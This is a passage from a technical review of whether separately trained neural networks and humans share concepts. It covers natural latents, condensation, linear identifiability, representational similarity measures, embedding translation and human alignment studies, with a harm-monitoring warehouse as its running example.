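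In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the canonical correlation between their representations, which would be 1 if a linear map connected them, stayed at about 0.001.

Differences in the probabilities that two networks give to unlikely outputs barely affect the divergence, but those outputs help determine the representation. For example, suppose one network gives a picture a 99.9 per cent chance of being a truck, 0.09 per cent of being a ship and 0.01 per cent of being a horse, and another network swaps the last two figures. The divergence is only about 0.0025 bits, yet the networks' log odds of ship against horse differ by 6.3 bits. This is worrying for safety because networks will usually give accidents a very low probability too.

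Nielsen and colleagues found a similar reordering in networks they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The divergence between their predictions was also not small, at about 1.1. The experiment shows that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations, but it doesn't show how often networks with nearly identical predictions have different representations. The networks also had to compress ten categories into two numbers, which makes reorderings unusually easy to produce.

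A stricter measure of agreement restores the guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance between networks that compares their log probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary, so that unlikely outputs also count. If the distance between two networks is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is how many numbers each representation contains. A bound above 1 guarantees little, so networks with representations of 1,000 numbers would need a distance below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to imply anything. In small artificial tasks, wider networks tended to learn closer distributions and more similar representations, so scale may help.

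*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves another bound, based on differences between the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. It also recovers a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence for models that give every output at least some minimum probability. Language models give most of their vocabulary almost no probability, so this second bound is probably weak in practice.

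These conditions are easier to check than those for natural latents. Engineers can read f(x) and g(y) directly, test whether the outputs vary enough, and estimate the distance from a sample of inputs. But the sample must include the situations that matter, because two networks can agree on ordinary footage and still differ on footage of accidents.

### A model of shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, make a stronger assumption about the world, which is that each object has a few attributes from a long list. They also assume that every model represents an object as a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes, plus some noise, with each model using its own vectors and weights. If the noise is small and the attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular, objects that share enough attributes are close together in every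 model. Distances between less similar objects can still differ between models.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Bangachev and colleagues found that a few features reconstruct most of the activity and that the feature vectors overlap little. But their model assumes that an object's attributes are the same for every network, which is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to establish. *Causality is Key* also warns that features can be easy to interpret without being the only way to divide up the activity.

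### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is about how to store information so that a mind can answer questions about it by reading few bits. It starts with several "given variables", which play the role of observables. The mind stores what it knows about them in pieces and labels each piece with its scope, the set of variables the piece is about. To answer a question about some of the variables, the mind must read every piece whose scope includes at least one of them. The score for that question is the number of bits the mind reads.

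Kirchner (2026) gives a simple example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen with equal probability from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word.

| How the mind stores the words | Bits read for words 1 and 2 | Bits read for all three |
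|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 4 | 6 |
| Topic under all three words, plus each choice | 3 | 4 |
| Topic under words 2 and 3 only, plus word 1 in full | 4 | 5 |
| Least possible | 3 | 4 |

Storing each word separately wastes space because every word contains the topic. The best arrangement stores the topic once, under all three words.

A condensation is perfect if every question takes the fewest possible bits to answer. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), any one variable in a piece's scope must then be enough to determine that piece, as any one word is enough to determine the topic. The pieces must also satisfy a certain pattern of conditional independence.

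Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any scope, the pieces in one mind with that scope or a larger one containing it, taken together, determine the corresponding set in the other mind, and vice versa. Individual pieces need not match, because the minds may store the same information at different levels. An approximate version of the theorem covers imperfect scores, but recovering a set of pieces in one mind may require a slightly larger set from the other.

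*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which any sufficiently large part of a piece's scope reveals the piece. If the scopes are also very different from each other, the pieces in the two minds should match one to one. Otherwise, a few pieces in one mind determine each piece in the other. A picture of a tree shows why one-to-one matching is harder to get. Measurements of a large branch help us work out the tree's shape, so it is hard to separate information about the tree from information about the branch unless one is much larger than the other. Eisenstat's worked example uses sums of rolls of biased dice, and Eisenstat would like less artificial examples.

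### Condensation compared with natural latents

Gillen and Chiang show that one can turn any natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the theorem that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation is more general because it allows many pieces with different scopes. In a collection of dogs, what all dogs share and what only the grey three-legged ones share can be separate pieces. But the number of possible scopes doubles with each extra variable, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

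Both theories assume that the two minds share the same basic variables, as Demski (2026) notes in *Condensation and Relevance*. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem lets the AI store raw footage, as long as the human concept is redundant. But Eisenstat's correspondence requires both minds to store information efficiently, which rules out a raw copy as the shared piece. If the footage contains 1,000 bits and the sound 10, a mind that stores all the footage as information shared by both would have to read at least 1,000 bits to answer a question about the sound.

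An AI could avoid this penalty by storing the footage and the sound separately. If the two share only one bit, such as whether a person is being harmed, the AI would read just one bit more than necessary, and only when asked about both. It could therefore have a nearly perfect score without a separate concept of harm. For rare harms the extra reading is even smaller, so the theorem guarantees little unless the error is much smaller than the information in the concept.

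The scores are also hard to compute for a real network. Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation, so Kirchner took features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, and estimated each feature's scope from the word positions it was correlated with. On artificial data with known shared concepts, features from a sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best score. They also beat two other methods on the openings of children's stories.

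On a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words came first, the autoencoder did worse than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The autoencoder used a separate yes-or-no feature for each of a few words, while principal component analysis made coarser splits that covered all 50. On random passages from the web, no method found concepts shared between word positions, perhaps because the positions were the wrong variables. Kirchner did not test whether two representations with good scores agree, which is the most important question for safety.

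The theory is still developing. One version replaces probabilities with the lengths of stored strings, but *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* shows that it fails on a random string of binary digits, each with a 70 per cent chance of being 1. Each digit carries about 0.88 bits on average, but storing it separately takes at least one whole bit, so recording the 70 per cent pattern saves no space.

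### How training produces linear concepts

A theory of learning dynamics describes how a network changes during training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study when a concept becomes linear, meaning that changing the concept's value moves the network's activity in the same direction whatever the context. They consider objects that are square or circular and red or blue. Their abstraction score, α, is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the network's activity. One runs from red circles to red squares, and the other from blue circles to blue squares. α is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

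The score predicts how well a detector will work in a new context. Suppose someone trains a shape detector on red objects and tests it on blue ones, and the blue squares and circles are on average four standard deviations apart. The formula that Yang and colleagues derive gives an error rate of about 2 per cent if α is 1, 16 per cent if it is 0.5, and 50 per cent if it is 0. A harm detector trained on day-shift recordings could fail on the night shift for the same reason.

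For a simple network, the final value of α depends on two ratios. Let ν_x measure how much the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they vary with shape alone. Let ν_y be the same ratio for the targets, which are what the network learns to predict. After long training,

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1, even if the inputs mix them heavily. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α reaches only one third. Developers could therefore make a concept more linear by choosing targets that depend on it in the same way in every context.

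The exact formula requires two yes-or-no concepts, a symmetrical dataset, and a network without the nonlinear steps that most networks use. It also assumes that the output layer is always the best one for the current representation. Yang and colleagues extend parts of the theory to more realistic networks. Deeper networks produce higher scores, and the size of the initial weights controls the highest score a network reaches during training. Nonlinear steps lower the score, and Yang and colleagues found evidence of this in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Removing those steps helped detectors carry over to new contexts. But the score of a deep image network trained on pictures of 3D shapes did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1.

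Engineers with labelled examples can measure α in a trained network, so they don't need the theory to check whether a detector works across the contexts they have tested. The theory is more useful for predicting what a planned training run will produce. It doesn't address whether a network will form a human concept that neither its inputs nor its targets distinguish.

### What each theory needs

Natural latents still offer the most direct way to connect a human concept to an unfamiliar AI, because they require few assumptions about the AI's internal structure. The other theories are more promising for finding a usable translator and predicting what training will produce.

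| Theory | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Can we check the assumptions in a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | Same predictions; the AI's latent mediates; the human concept is redundant | The AI's latent determines the concept | Partly; the mediation error is hard to bound |
| Identifiable latent-variable models | Auxiliary variables, interventions or a restricted model class | The latents are unique, up to permitted changes | Mostly not, since they concern how the data arose |
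| Linear identifiability | Two models of the same family; equal predictions; varied outputs | A linear map connects their last layers | Yes, but predictions are never exactly equal |
| Shared attributes | The same few attributes per object in every model; little noise | Similar objects are close together in every model | Partly, with sparse autoencoders |
| Condensation | Both minds store the same variables efficiently | Matching bundles of information determine each other | Only roughly, and for a few variables |
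| Learning dynamics | A simple network; two concepts; symmetrical data | A formula for how linear a concept becomes | Partly, with labelled data; real networks break some of them |

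## Do separately trained networks learn the same representations?

Separately trained networks often represent the same inputs as similar, but how similar varies much more between networks. Vision models and language models share broad categories more than fine distinctions. Engineers can translate between the representations of some text models without paired examples, but the features they extract from a single network change each time they repeat the extraction.

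### Two ways to compare networks

Two networks can have different numbers of neurons, and a neuron in one need not correspond to any neuron in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and compare which inputs each one treats as similar. Suppose three tiny networks each encode a picture as a single number:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
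| Cat | −11 | −1 | −11 |
| Dog | −9 | 1 | −5 |
| Car | −1 | −11 | −3 |
| Truck | 1 | −9 | 3 |
| Oak | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Pine | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the overlap between A and B is 1, because in both, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the truck, and the oak and the pine. In C, the dog is closest to the car and the truck is closest to the oak. A and C agree only about the nearest neighbours of the cat and the pine, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

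Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, takes every similarity into account:

1. Subtract each network's average, so that its numbers centre on zero. The numbers above already do.
2. Multiply the numbers for every pair of pictures. In A, the cat and the dog give (−11) × (−9) = 99, while the cat and the pine give −121. In B, the same pairs give −1 and −11. (For a network that uses many numbers per picture, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results.)
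3. Compare the two resulting tables, K and L, which have 36 entries each:

CKA = Σ KL / √(ΣK² × ΣL²).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It ranges from 0 to 1. For A and B, it is 42,436 / 164,836, or 0.26, and for A and C, it is 0.91.

The two measures can therefore disagree strongly. A and B have the same neighbours but arrange the groups differently, since A puts vehicles in the middle and B puts animals there. A and C have a similar overall layout but mostly different neighbours. With six pictures, randomly shuffling which picture goes with which number in one network would give an average of 0.2 on both measures, so the CKA between A and B is barely better than chance.

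### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same world. The proposal resembles Wentworth's convergence claim, but it concerns the overall arrangement of a network's representations instead of particular concepts.

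Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various designs, training goals and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than the models that did badly. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models only pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar.

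The highest overlap was only about 0.16 with k = 10, meaning that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks do have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which each event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity that such a network assigns to events a and b approaches

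log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. A vision network and a language network would arrive at the same table of similarities, because it makes no difference to how often events coincide whether one photographs them or describes them.

Real cameras and captions lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) criticises the argument for depending on this one-to-one assumption. A photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. In line with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer captions increased the overlap.

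### How much similarity is chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why network size alone can raise similarity scores.

One is width. Wider networks can spread their representations over more directions, which makes even unrelated similarity tables look alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after random shuffling as

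√(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of inputs and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of directions in which each network's representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks that each use 30 directions would score about 0.03. If each used 300, they would score about 0.29. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by luck is more likely.

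Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and finding the best score across all layers each time. They set a threshold c that only about 5 per cent of these chance scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, but found little evidence of convergence on a shared global arrangement. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

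Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.45. Calibration turns these scores into 0.29 and 0.18, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one. The threshold also tends to come from the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the real score.

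They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows how closely CKA followed model size, where 1 means CKA always rose as models got larger and −1 means it always fell.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

After calibration, the trend remained only in Pythia. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibration would clearly weaken it there too, but the raw scores grew faster than the threshold, so the result still fits their explanation. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any model family.

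This doesn't establish global convergence either. For LLaMA-1, the trend also reversed when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best, a reversal they had not predicted. The trend can also depend on whether extreme activation values are clipped before networks are compared, as Huh and colleagues do. When Shi and colleagues skipped clipping for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. We therefore still don't know whether networks are converging globally, and a developer could hardly base a safety case on a trend that changes direction with the preprocessing.

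### Neighbours and distances

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests which of these two differences matters.

For a global measure that ignores distances, You and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Two networks score well if their trees contain the same links, whatever their lengths. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. They concluded that global structure converges when it is measured only by which inputs are connected.

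The toy networks show a weakness in this conclusion. The tree for A links cat–dog–car–truck–oak–pine, and the tree for B links car–truck–cat–dog–oak–pine. They share three of their five links: cat–dog, car–truck and oak–pine. All three join nearest neighbours, so they don't show how the groups fit together. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, where about 88 per cent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. Networks also shared more of the links between more distant items than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no clear trend with size.

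You et al. have stronger evidence about distances. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. When a 10 per cent difference cut a link's weight to about 39 per cent, the local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. When a 1 per cent difference cut the weight by roughly as much, both scores fell to about 6 per cent. The tendency of larger models to match each other more closely also weakened.

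The networks differ in which pairs of inputs are further apart, not just in the scale of their distances. If they ordered all the distances the same way, a single increasing function could convert one network's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues looked for such a function, allowing it any increasing shape, and found that it explained barely more than simple rescaling did.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

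Most of these comparisons use the same 1,024 pictures and captions. In such a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. In a set of millions, a vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption naming the same make.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, but it means that the two models share almost none of an input's closest neighbours. The overlap was much more stable for pairs of models that both processed images or both processed text. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions closed the gap, and the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported levelled off in recent language models.

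Shi and colleagues argue that part of this fall comes from the measure, because the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer to the input than the ten nearest out of 1,024. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays fairly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The two groups largely agree that vision and language models share coarse structure but not fine structure.

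Shi and colleagues made the comparison finer by increasing a set of pictures from 256 to 16,384, and the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap barely changed for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point. A finer comparison therefore doesn't necessarily cause a large drop in overlap, and networks can agree in detail when they share a design and training data.

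Coarse agreement may not be enough for the warehouse. A vision model and a language model might both separate warehouses from kitchens, yet disagree about whether a worker lying under a shelf is more like an injured person or a mechanic doing repairs. Rare concepts may be a particular problem, because Bangachev and colleagues found that text models agree more about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise.

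### Untrained networks can look alike too

A high similarity score need not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and compared every pair. The average CKA was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for untrained versions with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435.

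The result shows that networks of similar design can process the same text in similar ways before training. Shuffling the inputs would not correct for this, because it tests only whether two networks respond to the inputs in related ways, and untrained networks evidently do. Researchers therefore need untrained networks as a separate control.

Usama and Chang go further and argue that training makes networks' representations less similar. But their comparison with untrained networks doesn't show that trained networks have less similar concepts, because an untrained network has no learned concepts to compare. It may represent texts as similar because of superficial features, such as repeated words. Training could replace these similarities with similarities in meaning, on which networks agree less closely but more usefully. The result also matters less for comparisons between pictures and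 captions, which have few superficial features in common.

Trained networks can also look more alike than untrained ones, depending on the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 on a small set of word pairs. CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained networks and 0.01 for the trained ones, but nearest-neighbour overlap was higher with training (0.18 to 0.30) than without it (0.05 to 0.06). Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few directions with unusually large values, which dominate CKA in trained networks. This probably doesn't fully explain Usama and Chang's result, since both of their measures favoured untrained networks.

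### Translation without a dictionary

A system that translates between two networks' representations is more useful than a score of how similar they are. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the meaning of a text. The system, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each of two models. Each model's embeddings come from different texts, so vec2vec never trains on two embeddings of the same sentence.

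The system converts both sets into a shared space and back out again. During training, it has to meet several requirements:

- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't distinguish them from real embeddings.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back returns close to where it started.
- Texts that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues then translated the embedding of a new text and looked for its closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. When the two models had different underlying networks, the closest match was the right text 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation, the closest match was almost never the right text. For some pairs, the translations kept enough meaning for the researchers to recover information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of private emails.

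These results are the best evidence that separately trained networks can share a detailed structure. But the text models were all built to place texts with similar meanings close together. The translators, which learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, also did much worse on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues tested them on medical records, accuracy in translating between different underlying networks was between 1 and 60 per cent. For CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers reported the best of several attempts.

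The drop on medical records matters for safety because engineers would most need a translator in unusual situations. The method also requires many embeddings from each side, so it is better suited to linking two networks than to linking a network with a person.

### Do the same features recur?

If networks shared individual concepts, the same features might appear in each. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work that found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in several vision models. But most neurons respond to a mixture of things, so researchers often compare features from sparse autoencoders instead.

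The features depend heavily on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with the same data and only the random starting point changed. Only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 features appeared in both. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, but Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoder features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the units the network uses. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise states that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

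Paulo and Belrose's result shows that researchers can't treat a feature as a natural unit just because an autoencoder found it. If one autoencoder finds a "person in danger" feature and another doesn't, a monitor that relies on that feature needs some other justification. The result doesn't show that different networks have different concepts, because both autoencoders were trained on the same network.

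Features can share structure even when they don't match one to one. Bangachev and colleagues found that vision and language models often agree more when compared by their autoencoder features than by their raw activity. They measured agreement by comparing which inputs had similar sets of features in each model. For example, one autoencoder might divide dogs by breed and another by colour, but both could place a poodle closer to a terrier than to a truck.

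### Do networks use what they share?

Two experiments tested whether shared information affects what a model does. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one language model's internal state into another's. For three pairs of models, the network picked out the right state from 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated state into the second model while it was writing. If the second model used the information, its output should have moved towards the question the first model had read.

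This happened in only one of the three pairs, from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and there in 23 per cent of 30 trials. Inserting the state for a different question never had this effect. The success rate was zero in both pairs that sent states to Mistral-7B, although the translations were just as accurate. An accurate translation therefore doesn't guarantee that the receiving model will use it, at least with this method.

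Usama and Chang looked for signals that predict whether a model will answer correctly. A detector trained on one model was right about another model 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 63 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing these signals changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the models' answers. The similarity between models, measured by CKA, fell from 0.875 in the layers before information about correctness became detectable to 0.274 in the layers after it. Models may therefore represent a problem similarly but process it differently.

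These results bear on the four senses of "match" in different ways:

| Sense of "match" | Most relevant evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model holds the same information | Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA | Vision and language models share information about broad categories |
| The information translates cheaply | Translation between text embeddings | It does for some text models on familiar material, and much less reliably elsewhere |
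| The concept is a distinct unit | Rosetta neurons and autoencoder features | Some units recur, but many features depend on how researchers extract them |
| The model acts on the concept | Inserting and removing signals | Shared signals sometimes affect behaviour, but usually only a little |

Low similarity scores are weak evidence that information is missing. Each of the toy networks A, B and C gives every picture a different number, so a picture's number in one network determines its number in the others, even though the networks arrange the pictures differently. High scores can hide a failure on one important concept because they average over many inputs.

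None of these results identifies a human concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone can't establish what a representation is about, since networks may agree because they learned the same spurious correlation. For example, two networks trained on the same accident reports might both learn to detect flashing lights instead of injuries. Their representations could match perfectly, but both networks would miss an injured worker whom nobody had found, because there would be no flashing lights at the scene.

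## Do AI concepts match human ones, and do they still match under optimisation?

People and AI models sort everyday things into similar categories, but they differ more in how they relate those categories to each other and which members they treat as typical. Training models on human judgements improves the match. A much harder test is to search for inputs that a model and people classify differently, and even the most robust image classifiers still fail it.

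### Odd-one-out judgements

Two networks can resemble each other because both learned the same wrong thing, so researchers also compare networks directly with people. In one common method, the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a truck, and picks the one least like the other two. Participants don't have to name a category, and researchers can fit a statistical model to many of these choices to find the properties, or dimensions, that explain them.

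*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) used this task to compare people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the study analysed 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions for each group. Many of the models' dimensions made sense to people, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". They closely matched the human dimensions and activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

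A network's dimension can resemble a human one and still respond to different things. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human choices with 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, a vision network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The similarities between objects inferred from the two sets of choices had a correlation of 0.55. People's choices depended mostly on what the objects were, while the network's depended more on how they looked. The best-matching dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, but the network's "animal" dimension also responded strongly to cages and mesh, and only weakly to some actual animals. People and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. A "person" dimension with the same flaw might respond to a jacket on a hook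 in the warehouse.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) separated three kinds of odd-one-out question and collected answers from 473 people. They tested several vision models before and after extra training on human-like judgements.

| Question | Example | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
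|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | A dog, a fish and a truck | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | Three breeds of dog | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | Two lions and a bus | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would score 33 per cent. Before the extra training, many models could separate one category from another but poorly captured how broad categories relate. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both text and images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

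For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model to predict odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. It predicted 61.7 per cent of them correctly, close to the maximum of about 67 per cent that disagreement between people allows. This model then labelled 10 million new sets of three photographs, and the other models learned from its labels. Some of them then matched the majority answer more often than people matched each other. On broad comparisons, their uncertainty also became more closely correlated with how long people took to answer (about 0.5, compared with at most 0.18 before).

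These results suggest that engineers can train a model to match people more closely, but that ordinary training may not be enough. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found that vision models generally match people less well on coarse similarity than on fine visual similarity.

This is compatible with the finding that vision and language models share broad categories but not fine distinctions, because a model can separate animals from vehicles without representing a dog as more similar to a fish than to a truck.

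### How language models group words

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, in experiments from the 1970s. They grouped each model's representations into clusters and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' best layers scored about 0.55. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

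The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model that organises the category the same way should place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most models, the correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a way of grouping items by adding the amount of information the groups retain about individual items to the spread of the items within each group, so a lower score means better compression. Sorting eight words into two groups of four retains log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, while sorting them into four pairs retains 2 bits but usually reduces the spread. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories.

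This is weaker evidence than the typicality result, because the clustering method chooses groups that minimise spread in the model's own representation. Those groups would probably have less spread than any categories that people drew up for other purposes. The study also needed access to the models' internals, so it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Results also depend on how researchers extract a concept. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave language models a few examples before extracting their representations. These representations predicted brain activity and human similarity judgements, in tests that included over 450,000 odd-one-out choices.

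Other studies similarly find partial agreement:

- Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. As the title says, models that learned only from text failed to match people on features tied to the senses and movement.
- *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models match people's ratings of sentences better than they match the pattern of similarities among those ratings. In a second round of tests, the correlation between these patterns reached 0.55 to 0.75 for sarcasm and Gen Z slang, still lower than the correlation between people.
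- *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested the embeddings that search and recommendation systems use, and found only moderate agreement with people's judgements about which items are more alike.

Typicality scores measure how well a model handles unusual members of a category. This matters for a monitor that detects harm, because unusual injuries are probably where its model's classifications would differ from people's. The monitor could still work if its model scored poorly on typicality, as long as the model classified the same cases as "harm" that people do.

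### Brains and language models

Researchers also compare language models' internal activity with human brain activity. A volunteer reads or listens to a story in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow, and a model processes the same text. The researchers then fit a weighted sum of the model's internal activity to predict the response at each point in the brain. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's brain score.

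*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used this approach. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better, and one found that each doubling in size adds about the same improvement. In a study of 25 models, training a model to follow instructions improved the match by an average of 6 per cent, but another study found no significant benefit after controlling for size.

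López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence broadly supports convergence between brains and models. But a larger model has more dimensions from which to predict brain activity, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. When one study in the review controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained models of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Other studies found that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match, so the number of dimensions probably doesn't explain all of it.

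*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites studies finding that language models' representations of captions also match brain responses to the pictures the captions describe. This suggests that the shared information concerns the content of the scene and not just the wording of the caption. But a brain score, like other average similarity scores, doesn't show whether any particular concept matches.

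### Learning from a model's confusions

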